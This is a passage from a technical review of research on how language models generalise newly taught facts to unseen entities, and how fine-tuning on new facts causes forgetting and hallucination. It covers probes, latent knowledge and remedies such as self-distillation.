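In these cases, the statistical link between name and value predicts success, and it limits how accurate any learner can be if it has only the name. The model learned nearly all of these links from the table itself. After training on 4.3 million facts, a 500-million-parameter model that started from random weights got 30.4% of the omitted facts right, compared with 32.6% for the same model with ordinary pretraining. Both had memorised all the training facts.

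These averages don't show how much of the success came from names. A company's status, for example, is probably "open" for most companies, so a model could score well on that field by always answering "open". The individual examples are therefore better evidence than the overall accuracy that names provided clues.

### More facts, and easier facts

With more training facts, the models' loss on omitted companies fell along a power law:

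L(D) = c · D^α

Here D is the number of training facts, c is a constant and α is negative. Each doubling of D cuts the loss by the same percentage. If α were −0.1, doubling D would cut the loss by 7%, and a tenfold increase would cut it by 21%. Loss in general pretraining follows a law of the same form, so Lu and colleagues suggest that models learn facts much as they learn other regularities in text.

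When names only partly determine the values, even a perfect learner has some loss left, equal to the average of −ln P(value | name). For the invented Orchard and Capital companies discussed earlier, this minimum is 0.47, however many companies the model trains on. The power law predicts that the loss falls toward zero as the number of facts grows, so it can hold only until the loss nears this minimum.

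Fields that were easier to memorise were also easier to guess for companies left out of training. If names and values are correlated, the model can learn one rule that covers many companies; otherwise it has to store each company's value separately, which uses more of its capacity. Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size, and estimated that memorising all 15 billion triples in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A developer could use the speed of memorisation as an early sign of how well a field will carry over to unseen companies, although a field with only a few possible values would be easy to memorise and guess even if its values were unrelated to the names.

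A logical connection between two facts doesn't save space in the same way. The researchers trained a small model on facts in both directions, such as from a company to its legal representative and back. It memorised less than half the share of facts that it did when trained on either direction alone. The share fell about as much when the backward facts concerned the same companies as when they concerned different ones, so knowing a fact forwards didn't help the model store it backwards. Nor did knowing the longitudes of two companies help it store the difference between them, even though the difference can be calculated from the longitudes.

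Models saved space when storing closely related fields of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, and learning both together improved memorisation of each. For both fields, the model goes from the company's name to the fact. A correlation seems to help a model only if it runs from what the prompt contains to what the model has to produce.

### Gene symbols and gene numbers

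Clues in names matter in pretrained models too. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) sorts facts that were absent from the training text but still predictable into those with shared words, those with clues in a name, and the rest. For name clues, it gives the example of Jean-Baptiste Say, whose name suggests that he spoke French. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that a language model may have learned from pretraining that "-ovich" is a typical Slavic ending.

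Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, compared meaningful answers with arbitrary ones for the same entities. Every human gene has a name, such as "tumor protein p53", a symbol that abbreviates or hints at the name, here TP53, and a number, here HGNC:11998. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 600 genes and tested it on 600 others. They did the same with numbered terms from the Gene Ontology and from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs of disease. These are the results for the entities left out of fine-tuning:

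| Question | Right before | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 83.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Symbol to gene name | 48.9% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Gene name to number | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene Ontology term to number | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Human Phenotype Ontology term to number | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning corrected about half of the wrong answers involving symbols and almost none of those involving numbers. The model memorised many of the Gene Ontology numbers it trained on, correcting 43% of them, but this didn't help with other terms.

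Pericharla and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for names and codes. For each name and its code, they took the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Only gene names and symbols were clearly closer than mismatched pairs. They conclude that learning extends to new entities only if the codes carry meaning for the model.

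Their comparison has a serious confound, which is how often each kind of identifier appears in text. In the biomedical literature they searched, a gene symbol appeared in an average of about 9,300 articles and a gene number in about one, so the model had far more chance in pretraining to learn the symbols left out of fine-tuning than the numbers left out. Fine-tuning may have taught the model how to form a symbol from a name, or it may only have made the model better at producing symbols it had already learned in pretraining.

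### Answers the model half knows

The name of a Gene Ontology term gives few clues to its identifier. The identifier for a cell's nucleus is GO:0005634, and nothing in the word "nucleus" suggests those digits. The ontology has 39,354 terms, so a blind guess would almost never be right. If a model gives the right identifier for a term left out of fine-tuning, it very probably learned something about that term and its identifier in pretraining.

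*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* tests this by looking for answers that a model can produce occasionally but not reliably. Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for each term's identifier 50 times, sampling each token according to its probability. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of the 50 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on 400 terms and tested it on 400 others after each of 20 passes, always taking its most probable answer. They set aside 21 of the terms left out of training because the model already knew them.

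Of the remaining 379 terms, the model got 22 (5.8%) right at some point. It had latent knowledge of about 40 of the 379 and none of about 338. The paper describes the success rate among the 338 as negligible. If all 22 successes were among the 40 terms with latent knowledge, the success rate for those terms was about 55%.

The paper's statistical model suggests a slightly less extreme split. Its hazard ratio of 13.67 means that terms with latent knowledge turned from wrong to right at nearly 14 times the rate of the others. Taken alone, that ratio would correspond to about 13 of the 40 terms with latent knowledge (33%) and 9 of the other 338 (3%). But the ratio is adjusted for how often each identifier appears in the literature, which accounts for some of the difference, so the real split probably lies between these figures and 55% against 0%.

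The test can miss weak knowledge. If the model gives the right identifier with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is 92% when p is 5% but only 39% when p is 1%, so some of the 338 terms may also have been half known.

Latent knowledge also predicted whether and how fast the model learned the terms it trained on. In a parallel experiment with 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, the model learned 98% of the terms it had latent knowledge of and 70% of the others. The terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 passes, and the others took 11.4.

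### Did the other facts teach it anything?

It is less clear that training on 400 identifiers taught the model anything about the omitted ones. The researchers counted a term as a success the first time the model got it right, even if the model got it wrong again after the next pass. Answers the model already half knew are the most likely to change when training disturbs the weights, and each had 20 chances to be counted as correct.

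Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) published a revised analysis in June, *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, with nearly the same result (22 successes among 378 terms and a hazard ratio of 14.17). During the same training, the model also got 24 of the 44 terms it had known at the start wrong at least once, and most of those 24 were omitted terms. Pericharla and colleagues also found losses when they compared answers before and after training in their gene experiments. For omitted Gene Ontology terms, 1.2% of answers became right and 1.3% became wrong, so there was no net gain.

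Another possibility is that fine-tuning taught the model the form of the answer. A model that has learned to reply with a seven-digit identifier may more often produce one it had partly learned before fine-tuning. The correct answers for left-out entities came early, after a median of three passes through the training data, which would fit this explanation. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi no longer call these successes generalisation, because that word suggests a mechanism they didn't test.

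To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on the correct identifiers of 400 terms and another on the same identifiers shuffled among those terms. If the second copy gave the right identifier for just as many terms left out of training, training on the correct pairings would not have helped.

### Relabelling a known relation

Mehri and Schütze (October 2026) ask which of a model's old facts can support learning something new, using new facts that no model could have already partly learned. They call an old fact *active* if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and *inert* if the model can recall it but can't build on it in the task at hand. For example, a model might reliably state that Munich is in Europe but fail to use this when learning a new fact about European places.

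The experiment gives each continent a random animal as its emblem, then trains the model on the emblems of some places without stating the rule. For example, Europe's emblem might be the crab and Asia's the zebra. The new answer for place u is π(e(u)), where e(u) is the original answer, its continent, and π is the random matching of continents to animals.

The researchers draw the animals from a list of 179 and hold out at least one place for each continent. They fine-tune all of the model's weights. Each emblem appears 80 times in training, in four wordings over 20 passes. They then ask about the held-out places in a fifth wording and check whether the right animal scores higher than the relation's other animals.

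The researchers excluded animals closely related in meaning to a relation's entities or answers. They also required the animal names to start with different tokens, because scoring used only the first token. All eleven models learned the emblems of the fine-tuning group perfectly for every relation, so incomplete memorisation can't explain differences in their answers about held-out places.

### What a linear probe measures

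Mehri and Schütze measure the linear readability of the original relation before fine-tuning, using a simple classifier called a linear probe. They give the model the start of a sentence about Paris's location and record its internal state h at the name "Paris". That state has thousands of numbers, so they reduce it to the 16 directions in which the states of different places vary most:

z_k = v_k · (h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1 to 16

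Here μ is the average state, v_k is the kth direction, and σ_k is how much the states vary along it. The probe then turns z into a probability for each continent:

probabilities = softmax(Wz + b)

The probe learns only W and b, so it can separate continents only with flat boundaries in this 16-dimensional space. If a flat boundary can separate European places from the others, the relation is linearly readable.

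A probe could score well by memorising its training examples, so the researchers test it only on places left out of its training. They divide the fine-tuning group into ten parts, train the probe on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing. They choose the model layer through a further round of testing within each set of nine. They don't use the held-out group in any of these steps. The final score is accuracy averaged over the answers, minus what the probe would get by always giving the most common answer. With five continents, that baseline is 0.20, so a probe that is right 80% of the time would score about 0.60.

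The probe's score would be the same if the researchers replaced the continent labels with animal names, because renaming the categories doesn't move the boundaries between them. The score therefore also measures how well a very simple classifier could learn the *new* relation from the original model's states. If full fine-tuning succeeds and fails on the same relations as this classifier, it probably works similarly, by attaching new labels to distinctions the model already represents clearly.

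Alternatively, the model could recall that Munich is in Europe and then look up Europe's animal. In that case, success should depend mainly on how well the model recalls the original relation.

### Seventy relations in eleven models

Of the 70 relations, 11 come from an existing set of factual relations, such as the city of a company's headquarters, and 53 come from a larger benchmark. The researchers made the other six from a shared pool of 300 towns. These cover each town's region, its country's official language, and its latitude, longitude, elevation and population bands. The 11 models have 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and include base models and models trained further after pretraining.

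The researchers calculated correlations across the 70 relations separately for each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rises with the predictor in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Predictor of success on held-out entities | Correlation, range over models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
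| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall of the original relation | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. By this measure, readability alone accounts for 76% to 85% of the differences between relations, and recall alone accounts for 40% to 55%.

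The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of entities in the fine-tuning group, and how often the entities' names occur in a large public collection of pretraining text. Each could make a relation both easier to read and easier to extend. To control for recall, for example, the researchers use a partial correlation:

r(X, Y given Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

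Success typically has a correlation of about 0.90 with readability and 0.70 with recall. If readability and recallTHEMSELVES correlate at 0.60, an assumed figure, the partial correlation with success is 0.84 for readability with recall held fixed, and 0.46 for recall with readability held fixed. Both results fall within the reported ranges. Much of recall's apparent predictive power thus seems to arise because relations a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable, though recall still has some connection with success of its own.

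The result also holds for words other than animals and for new random matchings. When the researchers repeated all 70 relations on one model with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Two more runs on animals, with new random matchings, gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.92, compared with 0.92 in the first run.

### What the wrong answers reveal

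To test whether the probe predicts answers about individual places, which correlations across relations can't show, Mehri and Schütze examined 37,571 wrong answers about held-out entities and translated each one back into the original relation. For example, if the model said Munich's emblem was the zebra, it had in effect placed Munich in Asia.

They then checked whether that answer was among the probe's top three answers for Munich, or among the original model's top three when asked about Munich's continent. They also tried three simpler explanations, such as the most common answer in the fine-tuning group. When several explanations fit an error, they split the credit equally.

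Some matches will happen by chance, especially if a model favours certain wrong answers. The researchers therefore shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong and counted the matches again.

| Source of the wrong answer | Share of errors | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's three highest-ranked answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Original model's three highest-ranked answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

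The probe beats shuffling by about 13 percentage points, compared with 4 for the original model's answers. So the fine-tuned model tends to confuse the same places as the probe, even when the original model would have recalled their continents correctly. But the probe accounts for only about a fifth of the errors. It is much better at predicting which relations will generalise than at predicting a model's answer for a particular omitted place.

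### How the three predictors compare

| | Clues in the name | Latent knowledge | Linear readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Lu and colleagues | *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* | Mehri and Schütze |
| Omitted entities | companies, wholly unseen by models without pretraining | mostly terms known from pretraining | real entities known from pretraining |
| What it predicts | which fields can be guessed | which terms become right | which relations carry over |
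| Main doubt | common values may inflate accuracy | answers may fluctuate without new learning | a third factor may cause both readability and success |

Only clues in the name can help with an entity that never appeared in the model's training data. The other two predictors depend on what the model learned in pretraining, so they mostly apply to entities that it saw then but that were left out of fine-tuning. No result on either predictor implies that a model can infer facts about a new employee or product that no text describes.

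Latent knowledge can't explain the results with animal emblems. The researchers chose Munich's emblem at random, so a model can't know it before fine-tuning. Yet models got many held-out emblems right. To get Munich's right, a model needed to know a different fact, the city's continent. A Gene Ontology identifier, by contrast, belongs to a single term, so training on other terms provides no category to extend. The two experiments therefore study different ways of getting an omitted entity right, and the emblem experiment is much closer to what most people mean by generalisation.

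Linear readability is harder to separate from name clues. The probe reads the model's state at the entity's name, which contains information about the name's spelling as well as facts about the entity. A probe for people's native languages, for example, might do well by detecting endings such as "-ovich". Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations whose answers were the first or last letter of a word, but subtler clues could remain, and none of their four controls measures them. The accuracy of a small classifier trained on the names alone, without a language model, could serve as a fifth control.

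A more basic reason for caution is that nobody experimentally changed how readable any relation was. The 70 relations differ in many ways, and one with sharply defined categories might be easier both to read and to extend, without either causing the other. The four controls make some explanations of this kind unlikely, but they can't rule out unmeasured factors. The correlation is therefore strong evidence of what to expect from a new relation, but only suggestive evidence of why some facts are active.

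### Changing readability directly

One way to test for a cause would be to make a relation less readable and see whether models get worse at extending it. An experimenter could find the directions that separate continents in the model's internal states and remove them each time the model reads a place name:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the probe uses. The experimenter would fine-tune the model with these directions removed on emblems, then test it on held-out places. Removing the same number of random directions from another copy would show how much damage comes from the removal itself.

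The test would be informative only if the altered model could still recall that Munich is in Europe. Otherwise, accuracy on emblems might fall simply because the model had lost that fact. Recall may well use some of the same directions, so the experiment might work for only some relations.

The opposite test would raise readability. Shi's added loss term moves a model's internal state for a phrase towards its state for "Japan", and a similar term could pull together the states of places on the same continent. A second copy of the model, trained without this term, would need the same amount of ordinary training on the continents, so that seeing the facts more often couldn't explain any difference. If the first copy then gave the right emblem for more held-out places, while both copies recalled continents equally well, readability would very likely be a cause.

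### Injecting the facts first

Invented entities would allow an even cleaner test. An experimenter could make up 200 towns with random names and assign each a real continent at random. They would fine-tune the model on the continents of all 200 towns, then on the emblems of half of them, and test it on the emblems of the other half. The towns in that other half would be partly described new entities, like the new people in the dax experiment.

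The experimenter would need two groups of models that recall the continents equally well but differ in how readable they are. Varied text offers a way to create such a difference, since it made attributes far more readable from people's names in the bioS experiments. The explanations would then make different predictions for the omitted emblems:

| If success depends on | Low readability | High readability | Towns with no stated continent |
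|---|---|---|---|
| clues in the name | chance | chance | chance |
| recall of the continent | high | high | chance |
| linear readability | low | high | chance |

Keeping recall equal would be hard, because varied text might improve both, as it did in bioS. The experimenter could give every model some practice questions about other towns, then compare only models with the same accuracy on continents.

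Injecting the facts could also go wrong. In the rote-learning experiments, Wu and colleagues found that practice questions no longer helped with other memorised facts when the training text gave only the two names, without the symbol for their relation. The text about the towns would therefore have to make clear that it was giving a continent. Later training can also erase earlier facts. When Lu and colleagues taught a small model companies' longitudes and then who wrote various books, its accuracy on the longitudes fell to zero. The experimenter would therefore have to retest the continents after teaching the emblems.

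*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) comes close to this design. It describes transformers trained on seven geometric tasks involving the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, then fine-tuned to add 100 invented cities in Atlantis. Some tasks made it harder for the model to fit the new cities into its internal map of the old ones, and including these tasks in fine-tuning made generalisation worse. A model can therefore have a clear internal map of the entities it knows and still fail to place new ones on it. An experiment with invented towns would need to probe those towns after injection, because a probe's success at reading the continents of Paris and Munich might be weak evidence that it will work for a town the model has only just learned.

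## Does teaching new facts make a model invent others?

A fine-tuned model may well answer a question about Lena Ostrow, whom no training text mentions, with a card colour rather than "I don't know". Researchers disagree about what such answers mean. If 60% of the cards in the training text are green, "green" is the best guess, and a model that gives it a probability of 60% has made a sound inference. The guesses about Chinese companies were useful in this way when the names contained clues. But a model might also answer "green" with 99% confidence, or only because every question in its training data came with an answer. Fine-tuning would then have taught it to guess, and guesses could also replace correct answers it used to give.

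Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either an unsupported answer about an unfamiliar entity or a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning. The two need separate measurements, because a model can forget which country Milan is in without becoming more likely to invent facts about an unfamiliar person such as Lena Ostrow.

### Facts the model knew and facts it didn't

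Many researchers suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to invent answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used real facts from EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. They first graded what the model knew by asking it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

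| Grade | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | right only in random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

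The researchers then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, models trained with the Unknown facts removed had almost the same accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts in the training data, and the Unknown facts had lowered test accuracy in proportion to their share of the data.

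A simple equation fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and Unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the training facts are Unknown, the equation predicts 40.1% accuracy when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, but by less than half as much.

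Training on Unknown facts alone shows most clearly what the model gained and lost. These are its scores on test questions of each grade:

| Test questions | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The model got slightly better at questions it had rarely or never answered correctly, but its score fell by 40 percentage points on questions it had known well. The gain on Unknown questions is small enough that it could come from guessing common answers. The score counts every answer except the right one as wrong, so a refusal scores the same as a confident falsehood.

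### Answering from the question alone

A model can become unable to recall a fact that it still stores. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that fine-tuning on poorly known facts teaches a model to give little weight to the entity's name and answer from the rest of the question. When asked for someone's occupation, such a model might say "actor" because it associates that word with occupations in general.

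They analysed a one-layer model in which attention divides its weight between the name and the question:

score(answer) = a × score from the name + (1 − a) × score from the question

Here, a is the share of attention on the name. In this invented example, the question "What is this person's occupation?" gives "actor" a score of 3 and every other occupation 1. Marie Curie's name gives "physicist" a score of 10, while the name of Ida Holm, an obscure botanist, gives "botanist" only 4. Neither name adds to the score for "actor".

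| Person | Attention on the name | Right occupation | "Actor" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 50% | 5.5 | 1.5 | physicist |
| Ida Holm | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | botanist |
| Marie Curie | 20% | 2.8 | 2.4 | physicist |
| Ida Holm | 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 | actor |

The link between Holm and botany is as strong as before, but the model no longer gives it enough weight. The model can no longer recall Holm's occupation when attention on the name falls below a third, whereas it can recall Curie's until attention on her name falls below a sixth.

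Training on unfamiliar names shifts the model's attention from the name to the question. An unfamiliar name doesn't help the model predict the answer, but the question at least makes common occupations more likely, so attending to the question lowers the average loss. Famous names have the opposite effect, because the model can lower its loss by attending to them. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for their one-layer model.

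Their theory predicts that the best way to improve answers about obscure people is to train on famous ones. Tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B supported this. Training on the better-known half of the facts beat training on the other half by 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 6% on PopQA and by 4% on EntityQuestions. The better-known half alone worked as well as the full data set. In their simulations, the model had seen every fact during pretraining, so even a fact that isn't new can cause this damage if the model learned it poorly.

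When a model has never seen an entity, the most common answer is also its best guess, so we can tell whether giving that answer is a fault from the model's confidence but not from its accuracy.

### Confidence about strangers

*How do language models learn facts?* measures that confidence in small models trained from scratch on invented biographies. A perfect model that knows nothing about a person would give each possible answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. With 200 equally common birth cities, its average loss would be ln 200, or 5.30. A model that instead puts 50% on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 5.96. Both models would guess the right city for one unfamiliar person in 200, so only the loss shows that the second model is overconfident.

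Early in training, the models predicted the attributes of people absent from the training text about as well as possible without information about them. Once the models began to learn facts about the people in the training text, they also made confident predictions about unseen people, and these were usually wrong. They were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training text, so a confidence threshold might catch some of these answers. The attributes were random, so there was no sound basis for inferring those of an unseen person. This happened during pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of this overconfidence.

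When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people, and it didn't happen when the models were fine-tuned on a subset of the original people. Mixing old biographies into the new data (replay) helped the models recover later but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

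The models' attention patterns changed very little throughout, which seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' account. The researchers attribute the effects to the feed-forward layers (MLPs), where new associations seem to overwrite old ones, and they reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention. The two explanations may apply to different situations. Ghosal and colleagues studied models learning a new question format, which may require different attention patterns, whereas the new biographies here had the same form as the old ones.

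### When a new fact leaks

A new fact can also turn up in answers about things the model knows well. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text claims that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this *priming* and define it as a ratio:

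priming = average over test prompts of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that prompt is 100.

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the new text's keyword before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, with very little above that threshold. The same threshold held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. This is a problem for teaching new facts, because a model often assigns low probability to facts it doesn't know.

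Learning about vermilion mostly affected other questions about colours, and had much less effect on questions about countries or jobs. The training was intensive, repeating the same text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. A word's probability can also rise by a large ratio and still be low, although the model did sometimes write "vermilion" in its answers.

### Fewer refusals, and Alençon everywhere

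Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found more direct evidence that models learn to guess. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B originally declined to answer 3,189 of 21,036 questions, or 15%. After they trained a LoRA adapter on one new fact, it declined 758. After ten new facts, it declined none. Every training example was a question with an answer, so the model was never rewarded for admitting ignorance during this training.

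The adapter trained on ten facts also reduced the variety of the model's answers. The researchers asked every question using ten prompts, which produced about 210,000 answers. The number of different answers fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and the French town of Alençon appeared 9,393 times. Adapters trained on 50 or more facts lost much less variety, so the loss seems to come mainly from overfitting a very small data set.

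Some questions outside the training data went from never right to always right. With ten training facts, 111 questions improved this way, at most ten of which could be the trained ones, while 409 went from always right to never right. In 27% of the 111 cases, the right answer was one that the model now repeated across many questions, such as "Alençon", so it could have been right by chance. In 21%, the original model had declined to answer. These categories overlap with others, and almost half the improvements fitted none of the researchers' explanations, so some could still reflect real inference.

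### Does the invented drug also cure malaria?

Newly taught facts do not always leak into a model's other answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, including that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked whether Hoibalbali is the cure for malaria, because a model that had learned only to connect Hoibalbali with cures might answer yes. They also asked what penicillin cures, and counted any answer as right unless it came from the invented fact.

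Accuracy on both kinds of control question stayed close to its starting value while the models learned the invented facts. Davidson and colleagues chose the learning rates and batch sizes partly to achieve this, so the result shows what careful training can do and may not hold for a typical fine-tuning run. The control questions also concern real diseases and drugs, and the models' existing knowledge of these could counteract the new association. Questions about a second imaginary disease were left out because they have no clear right answer. The test therefore covers leakage onto known entities but not guesses about unseen ones.

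They found a different problem when they replaced an invented fact with a new version. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they accepted the old answer as well as the new one.

Another experiment did test wholly unseen entities. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents that treated one false fact as true. They then named 24 invented things, including a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, alongside real things of the same kinds. For each entity e, they asked whether it was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words:

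p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

| | Real entities | Invented entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After training on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The models still recognised real things as real, but became much more willing to accept invented ones. Famous fictional places and characters, such as Hogwarts, were affected far less (the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925), so the damage was concentrated on names the models knew nothing about.

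This is good evidence that training on falsehoods weakens a model's ability to recognise when it lacks information. It doesn't show that teaching true new facts would do the same, or that the models would go on to invent details about the Ondari River. Also, 10,000 documents is an unusually large amount of training data for one fact.

### Why similar names do the damage

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared three explanations for the loss of old facts. The model may have learned to answer whether or not it knows the answer, it may have run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts may interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

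To test why learning new facts damages old ones, researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes like Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets perfectly. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 39 points from its peak. With codes, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. If the cause were a general habit of guessing or a lack of capacity, the damage should have been similar in both cases.

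Replacing parts of the names with code produced intermediate results. The similarity column below shows the average cosine similarity between the original model's representations of the invented places and its representations of real cities.

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
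| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Full name-like strings | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. It stores each fact as a link from a key, the vector for the entity, to an answer. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes Milan's score for Greece by about

learning rate × push towards Greece × (key of Bergadena · key of Milan)

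The last factor is the dot product of the two keys, which is large when the model represents the two names similarly. If enough of these pushes accumulate, Greece overtakes Italy as the answer for Milan. A code's key overlaps little with Milan's, so a push on one barely affects the other. Old facts should survive longest if the model favored them over the alternatives by a wide margin.

This explains why a model forgets facts better than it explains why it invents answers about entities it doesn't know. The researchers scored only questions that the model had once answered correctly, so training on the codes might have led the model to invent just as many answers about unknown places without affecting the score.

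### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedies prevent the model from learning new facts. Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing Unknown facts from the training data. Both options suit a developer who only wants to teach a question format, but they don't help someone who wants to teach the model those facts.

Kaplan and colleagues compared other options by training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then testing known facts left out of fine-tuning:

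| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | none taught | 95.8% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | about 91% |

Training only the attention weights does little harm to old facts but stores almost no new ones. The limited harm suggests that a shift in attention wasn't the main cause of the loss of old facts in this experiment.

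*Self-distillation* performed best for teaching new facts. The researchers first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the answer format, and keep a frozen copy as the teacher. They then train on all the facts with an extra penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(teacher's predictions ‖ model's predictions)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the KL penalty discourages it from changing its other predictions more than necessary. Penalties on changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, leaving the model right on 78% to 84% of old facts. They limit the size of the change, but even a small change in the weights can have a large effect on an answer.

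The advantage carried over to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation, which also slightly improved the quality of the model's responses. Training only attention gave 86.0% accuracy but lower response quality than ordinary fine-tuning. The models in the main experiments were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation also requires running the teacher alongside the model throughout training.

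Mixing in known facts gives less consistent results. When Pletenev and colleagues taught a model ten new facts, it got worse on 24.5% of questions. Adding ten known facts for each new one reduced this share to 15.8%. With 50 to 500 new facts, the same mixture slightly increased the share. With 3,000, it reduced the share again, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten passes, compared with 98% without the known facts. KnownPatch, the method in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), adds a small number of known facts only late in training, which should interfere less with learning the new ones.

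That work also cites an earlier finding that models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they were trained on. This suggests pairing some unfamiliar names with "I don't know" in the training data. A developer can't do this with the names whose facts the model is meant to learn, but could add other invented names.

Two methods from Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50% to 95% while preserving the model's ability to learn the text. "Stepping-stone" augmentation changes the training text. "Ignore-k" discards the largest updates to the weights, whereas the usual practice is to keep those and drop the small ones.

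Sutradhar and Roger's method avoids much of the damage to the model's ability to distinguish real entities from invented ones. They train one model on documents about many false facts. Each document starts with a tag stating its fact, so the model learns to act on whatever the tag contains. The difference between real and invented entities stayed at 0.842, but the fact has to be in the prompt every time, so this is an alternative to knowledge injection.

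### Can a remedy tell good inference from bad?

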